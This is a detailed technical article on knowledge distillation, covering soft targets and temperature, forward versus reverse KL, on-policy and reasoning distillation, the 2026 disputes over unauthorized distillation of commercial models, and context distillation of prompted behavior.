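# Knowledge distillation: training a student model on a teacher's outputs

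## How a student model learns from softened probabilities

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large, accurate and expensive to run, while the student is small enough for a phone or for a service with millions of users. Engineers first used distillation to compress models. Developers of language models now also use it to store prompted behavior in a model's weights, so that the prompt is no longer needed, and to transfer safety training from one model to another. The mechanism is easiest to see in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as images of handwritten digits into a fixed set of classes.

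### Logits, probabilities and loss

For each input, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 10, 4 and 1 for the digits 2, 3 and 7 become probabilities of about 0.997, 0.0025 and 0.0001.

Ordinary training compares these probabilities with a hard label, which puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on every other. The usual measure of the mismatch, or loss, is the cross-entropy. For a target distribution p and a model's distribution q it is

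H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

With a hard label, only the correct class contributes to the cross-entropy sum. Distillation uses the same formula but replaces the target p with the teacher's whole distribution, whose entries are called soft targets. The inputs used for this training make up the transfer set, which does not need to be labeled.

Many papers write the distillation loss as a KL divergence instead, KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). This equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of p, which is constant because the teacher does not change during the student's training, so both losses train the student identically. The order of the distributions matters. If p is 0.753, 0.168 and 0.079 and q is one third for each class, KL(p‖q) is about 0.38 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.44.

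### From model compression to temperature

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced the idea in 2006 as "model compression". Their teachers were ensembles, which are groups of models whose predictions are combined. They ran unlabeled data through an ensemble, recorded its scores, and trained a single small neural network on them. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) reports that these students had 1000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

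Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to copy deep ones by matching the teacher's logits with a squared-error loss. They avoided probabilities because the softmax turns logits of 10, 20 and 30, for example, into roughly 2 × 10⁻⁹, 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.9999, and a cross-entropy loss on these numbers depends almost entirely on the third class. On TIMIT, a corpus of recorded speech, a shallow network trained on the labels got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong. A shallow student with about as many parameters, trained on the averaged logits of nine convolutional networks, got 21.6% wrong, slightly better than a deep network of similar size at 21.9%. The shallow network evidently had enough capacity to represent the better function, but did not learn it from the labels.

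Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its present form and name. They divide every logit zᵢ by a temperature T before the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T gives a more even distribution. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the teacher and freeze it.
2. Run each input of the transfer set through the teacher and compute soft targets at a temperature above 1.
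3. Run the same input through the student and compute its probabilities at the same temperature. The cross-entropy between the two distributions is the soft loss.
4. Where a correct label exists, compute a hard loss as well: the cross-entropy between the label and the student's probabilities at T = 1, from the same student logits.
5. Multiply the soft loss by T², take a weighted sum of the two losses, and update the student.
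6. After training, run the student at T = 1.

Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard loss. The method has barely changed since. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, use it for students made of logic gates, with the loss αT²·KL(teacher‖student) + (1 − α)·(hard loss). Papers differ in which loss α multiplies, which matters when copying settings. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, apply α to the hard loss and list 0.9 as a popular value, along with temperatures of 3 to 5. In Suh and Jha's formula, an α of 0.9 would weight the soft loss instead.

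### The gradient and the factor T²

Training changes the student according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. Call the student's logits zᵢ and the teacher's vᵢ, with probabilities qᵢ and pᵢ at temperature T. Since log qⱼ = zⱼ/T − log Σₖ exp(zₖ/T), raising zᵢ changes log qⱼ at the rate (1 − qᵢ)/T when j = i and −qᵢ/T otherwise. Weighting these rates by −pⱼ and adding them up, with the pⱼ summing to 1, leaves

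∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

When T is large compared with the logits, exp(x) is close to 1 + x. If the logits of each model also average zero on each input, qᵢ is close to (1 + zᵢ/T)/N for N classes, pᵢ is close to (1 + vᵢ/T)/N, and the gradient becomes

∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²)

Apart from the constant in front, this is the gradient of the squared difference between the logits. Ba and Caruana's method is therefore the high-temperature limit of distillation, with one difference. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so matching probabilities cannot transfer that constant at any temperature, while minimizing squared error on the logits does.

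The formula also shows why step 5 multiplies the soft loss by T². The soft loss's gradient contains one factor of 1/T from dividing the logits and another from the two distributions becoming more similar as they flatten. Without the correction, raising T from 2 to 10 would shrink this gradient about 25-fold, and the hard loss would dominate. Multiplying by T² keeps the two losses roughly in balance while different temperatures are tested.

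To see how temperature affects training, suppose the student in the digit example starts with equal logits, so it gives each of the three digits a probability of one third.

| | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's logit | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 1 | 0.997 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| Teacher's probability, T = 4 | 0.753 | 0.168 | 0.079 |
| Gradient from a hard label | −0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
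| Gradient from soft targets, T = 1 | −0.664 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| Gradient from soft targets, T = 4, times T² | −1.68 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| High-temperature limit, times T² | −1.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so every version raises the logit for 2 and lowers the others. At T = 1, the soft targets have almost the same effect as the hard label, pushing the logits for 3 and 7 down equally to within one percent. At T = 4, the push on the 7 is about 50% stronger than the push on the 3, so the student learns that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. Another image of a 2 might look more like a 7 than a 3.

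Hinton called this information in the probabilities of the wrong classes "dark knowledge" in talks reported in FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge*. It is also present at T = 1, but the probabilities are so small that they hardly affect the loss. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier will rarely mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but will do so far more often than it mistakes the BMW for a carrot.

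A higher temperature is not always better. It gives more weight to the teacher's most negative logits, which may be largely noise because the teacher's own training hardly constrained them. These logits may also hold useful information, and Hinton and colleagues treated which effect is stronger as a question to settle by experiment.

### The 2015 experiments

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" first reports tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1200 units and was trained with strong regularization (measures that keep a network from fitting accidents of its training data) and on images shifted by up to two pixels. It made 67 test errors. A smaller network with 800 units per layer and no regularization made 146. When that network also had to match the teacher's soft targets at temperature T = 20, it made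 74, although the images used to train it were not shifted.

The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units per layer, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well, but with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best. This suggests that ignoring the most negative logits helps a very small student.

In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student then made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1010 images of a 3, mostly because its learned bias for that class was far too low. After they raised the bias by 3.5, the student classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly without ever having trained on one. They chose 3.5 to optimize performance on the test set, so the 98.6% slightly overstates the method's accuracy. But adjusting one bias cannot teach a network the shape of a 3, so the student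 must have learned it from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

The commercial test used a speech recognizer with 85 million parameters, similar to the one in Android voice search. A single model classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and an ensemble of ten models classified 61.1% correctly. One student distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%, which is over 80% of the gain. The ensemble and the student both had a word error rate of 10.7%, compared with 10.9% for the single model. With only 3% of the training data, accuracy was 44.5% using hard labels and 57.0% using soft targets. However, the teacher that produced the soft targets had trained on all of the data, so the targets gave the student some information from the other 97%.

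### Why soft targets help

Hinton and colleagues offered two reasons for these results. Soft targets carry information about which classes resemble each other, and they make the gradient vary less from one training example to the next. Later researchers have tried to separate these two effects, and some have argued that soft targets mainly act as a regularizer.

The explanation with the most mathematics behind it is that softened probabilities can reduce the variance of the training loss. If people would read a blurred digit as a 2 seven times in ten and as a 3 otherwise, a hard label records one of those readings and presents it as certain. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that a loss computed from the true probabilities has the same expected value as one computed from hard labels and never a higher variance. Real teachers only estimate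 the true probabilities, and larger errors do more harm to the student. Menon and colleagues therefore propose judging a teacher by the quality of its probabilities, for instance by its cross-entropy on held-out labels, rather than by its accuracy. They distilled teachers of increasing depth into a fixed small network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teachers' accuracy kept rising with depth, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

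*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) argues for applying the temperature only to the teacher's softmax. If the goal is to estimate true probabilities, there is no obvious reason to apply it to the student's as well.

Cho and Hariharan also found that larger teachers often produce worse students, but they attribute this to the student being too small to imitate them. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a small network trained on labels had 30.24% error. Distillation made it worse with each of three teachers, from 30.57% with the smallest to 30.95% with the largest. Switching off the soft loss partway through training lowered the errors to between 29.0% and 29.4%, though the largest teacher still produced the worst student. A higher temperature did not help, which counts against the idea that large teachers are simply too confident. The two explanations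 are compatible, and both are reasons to try several teachers in practice.

Lower variance might improve the finished student or only speed up its training. Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction*, show that for linear models with teacher and student of the same form, the distillation gradient on each example is the student's ordinary gradient minus a multiple of the teacher's. Both gradients come from the same example, so part of their noise cancels. How much cancels depends on the weight of the soft loss and on how close the teacher is to the optimum, and a badly chosen weight can add noise. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, prove that for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, training on labels and training on a teacher's outputs lead to the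 same solution, but distillation has less error during training whenever the labels are noisy. In their language-model test, a small GPT-2 distilled from a medium one reached a given loss in fewer steps than a small GPT-2 trained directly on the text, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text.

This seems to conflict with Menon and colleagues' conclusion that the student itself improves. Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about the information available to the teacher. In Xie and colleagues' finite-data theorem, teacher and student fit the same examples, so the teacher's only contribution is smoother gradients. Menon and colleagues' ideal teacher supplies the true probabilities, which no finite sample contains, and they measured the largest benefit when the student had few examples. The speech model trained on 3% of the data also had few examples.

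Born-again networks are hard to explain with this reconciliation. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues gave each student the same architecture and data as its teacher, with new random starting weights and no raised temperature. On CIFAR-100, the students still beat their teachers in all four sizes of DenseNet, an image network. Two language models also improved, the larger from a test perplexity of 71.87 to 68.56 (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the gains were small, and three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

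Furlanello and colleagues then tested the components of the soft targets separately. In one version, they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes, which keeps the targets equally soft but removes the information about which classes are similar. In the other, they trained on hard labels and used the teacher only to give more weight to examples on which it was confident. The table gives test error on CIFAR-100 in percent.

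| DenseNet | Teacher | Student, intact soft targets | Student, shuffled | Student, confidence weights only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Shuffling the probabilities among the wrong classes preserved between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement. The rest depended on which wrong class got which probability, so dark knowledge in the strict sense explains only part of the improvement. These shares are rough, because two students of the smallest network that differed only in random seed had errors of 16.95% and 17.61%. Weighting examples by the teacher's confidence appears to explain even less. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) repeats the confidence-weighting test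 on CIFAR-10, with weights shuffled between images or drawn at random, and concludes that the teacher's confidence is not an effective ingredient.

Regularization probably explains the benefit that remains after shuffling. Label smoothing, an older technique, moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others equally. In *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2020) point out that this amounts to distilling from a teacher that gives every class the same probability, and so provides no information about the input. They compared label smoothing with their own method, in which a network learns partly from its predictions one epoch (one pass through the data) earlier, when it was usually a worse model. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing reduced the error of a ResNet-18, another image network, from 24.18% to 20.94%, and their method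 reduced it to 20.82%. For a DenseNet, label smoothing reduced the error from 20.05% to 19.80% and their method reduced it to 18.73%, so the informative targets mattered much more there.

*Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) describes same-size distillation as a regularizer whose effect weakens when the loss includes true labels. The born-again results for DenseNets also fit this view, since all four students did better on the teacher's outputs alone than on outputs and labels together. The recurrent language models, however, improved only with both. Furlanello and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the image teachers had reached 100% accuracy on their training data, while the language teachers were far from fitting theirs.

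Repeating distillation, with each student becoming the next teacher, does not always improve accuracy. Cho and Hariharan ran five generations. A network with 690,000 parameters ended at 6.1% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.4% when trained from scratch, but one with 70,000 parameters ended at 13.5%, compared with 12.6%. In all four of their comparisons, an ensemble of the successive generations performed worse than an ensemble of the same number of independently trained networks.

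## Choosing the training signal and text for language models

A language model is a classifier that repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Soft targets work as they do for images, except that the input to each prediction includes all the text so far. Anyone planning a distillation must therefore choose both a training signal and the text to train on. The student can copy the teacher's internal activations, its token probabilities or only its text, and either model can write the text that both read during training.

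### Features, probabilities and text

Feature matching trains the student to copy the teacher's internal activations, so it requires access to the teacher's internals. *FitNets* (Romero and colleagues, 2015) trained a middle layer of a thin, deep image network to predict a middle layer of its teacher, using an extra layer to convert one width into the other. Attention transfer (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2017) instead matched maps of where in an image the activations were strongest. TinyBERT and MiniLM later compressed BERT, Google's 2018 model for analyzing text. TinyBERT (Jiao and colleagues, 2020) paired each student layer with a teacher layer and matched their hidden states and their attention weights, which record how much each token draws on every other. MiniLM (Wang and colleagues, 2020) copied only the last layer's attention weights and the similarities between the vectors that those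 weights combine. Both are tables with one row and one column per token, so their size doesn't depend on the network's width.

Logit distillation needs only the teacher's output probabilities, and applies the soft-target loss at every position of a text. But a vocabulary can have 150,000 tokens. At two bytes per probability, the targets for a million tokens of text would then take up about 300 gigabytes, so engineers often store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens or run the teacher alongside the student. The two models normally also need the same vocabulary, so Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) took each teacher and student from one model family in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*.

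Sequence distillation needs only text. Kim and Rush introduced it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Ideally, the student would match the teacher's distribution over whole translations y of a sentence x, with the loss

−Σ_y p(y|x) log q(y|x)

where p is the teacher and q the student. The number of possible translations is far too large for this sum. Kim and Rush replaced it with a single translation ŷ that the teacher considers likely, which leaves −log q(ŷ|x), the ordinary loss for training on a text. Their best student ran about ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. The vocabularies can differ, because the student can split the teacher's text into its own tokens. The cost is that each position now supplies a hard label, so the student sees the teacher's uncertainty only if it trains on several sampled responses to the same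 prompt.

### Forward and reverse KL

An engineer with access to the teacher's probabilities also has to choose the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL is KL(p‖q), with the teacher's distribution p first, and reverse KL is KL(q‖p), with the student's distribution q first. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice matters when the student is too small to match it or has not finished training. Suppose the teacher assigns equally high probability to two tokens and low probability to a third.

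| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| Broad student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL weights each mismatch by the teacher's probability. The narrow student gives token C too little probability, which adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, to its score, so the broad student has the lower forward KL. Reverse KL weights each mismatch by the student's probability. The broad student gives a third of its probability to token B, which adds 0.94 to its score, so the narrow student has the lower reverse KL. In generated text, the broad student would produce a bad token one time in three, while the narrow one would write acceptable but less varied text.

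The two losses also have different gradients. For the logit of token i, the gradient is qᵢ − pᵢ under forward KL and qᵢ[log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − KL(q‖p)] under reverse KL. For the narrow student's token C, these come to −0.47 and −0.08, so forward KL pushes C's logit up about six times as hard. Because the reverse KL gradient is multiplied by qᵢ, it has little effect on tokens to which the student assigns very low probability.

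The names are not entirely standard. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) calls KL(q‖p) "forward", so it is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name when copying a method.

### On-policy distillation

A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no training in continuing its own. In use, it must continue whatever it has written, including mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and one error can lead to the next. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. On-policy distillation corrects it by training the student on text that the student writes. In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, a "policy" is a model that chooses actions, which in this case are tokens.

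1. Take a batch of prompts and have the current student write a response to each.
2. Run the teacher over the prompt and response, without having it write anything, and record the log-probability it gives to each token yₜ in the response.
3. Subtract the student's log-probability for the same token: Δₜ = log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ).
4. Treat Δₜ as a constant and update the student to reduce −Σₜ Δₜ log q(yₜ). This makes a token more likely if Δₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative.
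5. Return to step 1 with the updated student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, Δₜ is about −1.1 and training makes the token less likely. The average of Δₜ over the tokens the student might have chosen at a position is the negative of the reverse KL there, so the procedure reduces reverse KL using only one token per position. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions that need more computation, one computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary and the other over the student's k most probable tokens.

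The method for language models goes back to MiniLLM (Gu and colleagues, 2024) and generalized knowledge distillation, or GKD (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). MiniLLM adds up the log-ratios from each token to the end of the response, so the training signal for each token also reflects what follows it. GKD compares the teacher and student at each position separately, and it can mix student-written text with a fixed dataset. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, includes a GKD trainer with settings for the divergence and the share of student-written text.

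### When student-written text helps

On-policy distillation requires new student-written text throughout training, while teacher-written text can be reused. To test whether the extra computation improves accuracy, Piskorz and colleagues independently varied the source of the text (student or teacher), the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate (the size of each update). They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter models on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Forward KL reached 71% to 73% in every combination. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on student-written text.

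Piskorz and colleagues also tested the common belief that on-policy training protects a model's other abilities. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower learning rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made much less difference. Student-written text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task, but this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. For small students like these, forward KL on teacher-written text at a low learning rate looks like a sensible default.

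A compromise that takes less compute is to have the student write its responses once, before training, and reuse them. The student still recomputes its own probabilities at every update, but the teacher needs to run only once. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with the standard method for 17 pairs of models with 1.5 billion to 235 billion parameters, all trained on mathematics problems. Reusing the initial responses gave better results in 14 pairs and scored 0.1 to 2.6 points lower in the other three. It was also up to 11.4 times faster.

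Reused responses tended to have a larger advantage over fresh ones when the student and teacher were less similar at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the two models' 64 most probable tokens at every position of the student's responses and calculating the share that appeared in both lists. In a pair with an overlap of 62.5%, a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters scored 18.3% on competition mathematics before training, 44.9% after training with fresh responses and 57.4% after training with reused ones. Its teacher scored 62.1%. In a pair with an overlap of 89.3%, both methods reached 74.1%. Across all 17 pairs, the correlation between overlap and the advantage of reused responses was −0.73.

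This is probably because fresh responses can get worse during training. With a dissimilar teacher, they tend to grow longer and fill up with repeated self-corrections, until the student is writing text that the teacher would rarely produce and whose continuation the teacher predicts poorly. Teacher-written responses gave worse results than the student's initial ones in both pairs where Zhao and colleagues tried them. These results agree with Piskorz and colleagues' finding that reverse KL works best on student-written text, and suggest that the text need not be fresh. Measuring the overlap takes little computation, so it is worth doing before on-policy training.

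The choice of teacher can matter more than the choice of method. Yang and colleagues gave each of two students two teachers, one a larger model with similar training and the other a model that had received additional reinforcement learning. For each pair of teachers, they collected 7,000 mathematics problems that both solved and 7,000 that both failed, based on one attempt per problem. The table gives the change in the student's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points.

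| Student (score before) | Teacher | Problems the teachers solved | Problems the teachers failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (25.5) | JustRL-1.5B, extra reinforcement learning | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (25.5) | R1-Distill-7B | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (13.0) | Qwen3-4B-RL-Math, extra reinforcement learning | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (13.0) | Qwen3-8B | +0.2 | +1.2 |

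The teachers with extra reinforcement learning helped the student even on problems those teachers had failed, while the larger teachers hardly helped at all. The student therefore must be learning something other than the answers. Yang and colleagues argue that it partly learns where in a solution the teacher spreads its probability over several ways to continue. When they transferred this pattern from a successful teacher to an unsuccessful one, while preserving the second teacher's preferences among tokens, the student improved. They also found that the best teacher was the one whose pattern initially correlated least with the student's. This suggests that a student gains less from a teacher whose pattern it already shares, but the evidence comes from only two students.

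A teacher that cannot solve a problem may therefore still give useful feedback, but its feedback on a particular response can also be harmful. The teacher may assign high probabilities to a wrong solution written in a familiar style and low probabilities to a correct but unusual one. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages Δₜ over each response and discards the response if a wrong answer has a positive average or a right answer has a negative one. This raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 40.68% to 45.88% for a student with 4 billion parameters, and from 44.34% to 49.43% for one with 8 billion. The filter requires no additional text from either model, but it needs an automatic check of the final answer, so it cannot be used for most open-ended writing.

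Armandpour and colleagues sampled many continuations after each possible token to estimate which tokens made a correct answer more likely, and computed the update that would help the student most. They then measured the cosine similarity between this ideal update and the distillation update, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, the similarity averaged 0.058 on responses that ended in a wrong answer and 0.001 on those that ended in a right one. Both averages are very low, and many disagreements between teacher and student are only about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4". The results suggest concentrating the teacher's feedback on responses with wrong answers, but the researchers did not train any students that way.

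### Distilling written reasoning

Most of these experiments used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Text from such a teacher includes the method as well as the result, which has made plain sequence distillation much more powerful. In the best-known example, from January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 training examples, roughly 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems, filtered out solutions with wrong answers, and trained the students on this text alone. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, while R1 scored 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-parameter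 base model, the resulting model scored 47.0%.

Developers now often train a student on teacher-written solutions first and use on-policy distillation later. Armandpour and colleagues list the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among those who use on-policy distillation. The first stage is useful for a base model, which has learned only to continue text and cannot yet write good solutions. A student that already follows instructions may not need it. In both teacher-student pairs where Zhao and colleagues added a round of training on teacher-written solutions, the student ended up worse than when it was trained on its own initial responses alone.

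An influential earlier study suggested that training on a teacher's text transfers little ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's responses. Human raters judged the imitators' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but the imitators made little or no progress on benchmarks for tasks that the training data did not cover well. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style. Since then, base models have become much stronger, and the training text contains long worked solutions with checked answers instead of mostly short replies. DeepSeek's students clearly gained ability as well as style. Coverage still matters. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distilling from commercial models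 as very uneven, with the largest gains in areas where a developer has no full training process of its own.

### Access to the teacher

A developer with the teacher's weights can use any of these methods. Commercial models are usually available only through an API, which lets other programs send prompts and receive responses, and this generally limits the developer to sequence distillation. The provider may also show only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an October 2026 article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic tested how much this protects its Claude models. Students trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and students trained on summaries scored 71.8%, so summaries evidently withhold some of the benefit, but far from all of it.

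Distillation without the provider's permission became an international dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. In September, a joint US advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), also accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, while acknowledging that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. Some of the advisory's details look unreliable, since it dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists models that came out later, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests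 for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice and said that some US companies had distilled Chinese models. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that new defenses had reduced the amount of data taken by 90% to 99%.

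## Distilling prompted, amplified and safe behavior

In most of the language-model experiments so far, the teacher was a larger or better-trained model than the student. But a teacher only has to behave better than the student during training. It can be the student's own network with a good prompt, a model that refuses harmful requests more reliably, or a person working with many copies of the student. Developers use these teachers mainly to change how a model behaves, not to make it smaller.

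### Context distillation

A long prompt can make a plain language model act as a polite assistant. However, the model must process the prompt in every conversation, and the prompt takes up part of the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Context distillation trains the model to behave without the prompt as it does with it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method with the loss

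L(θ) = KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. This is forward KL, with ordinary text as the transfer set.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from giving it the prompt. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list becomes more likely to write such lists, but does not predict that a new text will begin with 64. Context distillation instead trains the model to predict what would follow the prompt.

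The prompt in the 2021 experiments contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. None showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. The training took three steps.

1. Put the prompt in front of a sample of text. Half of the samples came from general training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, with the answers labeled as the assistant's.
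2. Run the prompted model, which had 52 billion parameters, over the sample and store its 50 highest log-probabilities at each position.
3. Remove the prompt and train the student to match the stored probabilities, treating all other tokens as a single 51st category.

The same stored probabilities trained students of every size, so all but the largest student also had a bigger model as their teacher.

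On about 200 comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. The two methods also reduced toxic text by similar amounts in the larger models. Crowdworkers who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one in about 54% of comparisons. They preferred the full prompt to a prompt with only one conversation by a similar margin, so distillation seems to have lost about as much as cutting 13 of the 14 conversations. Askell and colleagues also found that context distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt shrank considerably when they gave both models a short prompt afterward. Context distillation is therefore most useful when the model will run without a prompt.

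### On-policy context distillation

In the 2021 method, the student never trains on its own responses, so it suffers from exposure bias. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use on-policy distillation instead, with a prompt c that only the teacher reads. The student writes a response y to a question x, and the teacher is by default a frozen model. With q for the student and p for the teacher, the loss is the average reverse KL over the response, computed from the student's 256 most probable tokens at each position:

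(1/|y|) Σₜ KL(q(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(·|c, x, y₍<t₎))

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before token t. Ye and colleagues tested the method on two system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. One was for multiple-choice medical questions. The other, a "safety" prompt, was for deciding whether a text is offensive or hateful, so it did not test whether a model refuses harmful requests. In the table, teacher and student are the same size, and the figures are accuracy in percent.

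| Task | Model | No prompt | Prompt | Context distillation | On-policy version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

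Both kinds of distilled model beat the prompted model in all six comparisons, although the prompted model was their teacher. One likely reason is that the students were trained on questions similar to the test questions, while the prompted model had no such training. Some of the improvement may also be in following the answer format. Llama-3.2-3B's 30.7% on yes-or-no questions is worse than random guessing, which suggests that many of its answers were unusable. The distilled scores are probably also slightly too high, because each averages the three best checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the prompted model had no such selection.

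The on-policy version also seemed to preserve other abilities better. After distillation on the safety prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored about 4 points higher on the medical questions than one trained with ordinary context distillation. But Piskorz and colleagues found that who wrote the training text made little difference to forgetting. The results may be compatible, because Ye and colleagues changed both the author and the direction of the KL divergence.

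Keeping the teacher frozen mattered more. Accuracy on the medical questions was 56.8% with a frozen teacher and 50.0% when the teacher was the student's current version with the prompt added. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it was 53.9% with the frozen teacher and 18.8% with the changing one. A teacher that changes with the student can pass the student's new mistakes back to it.

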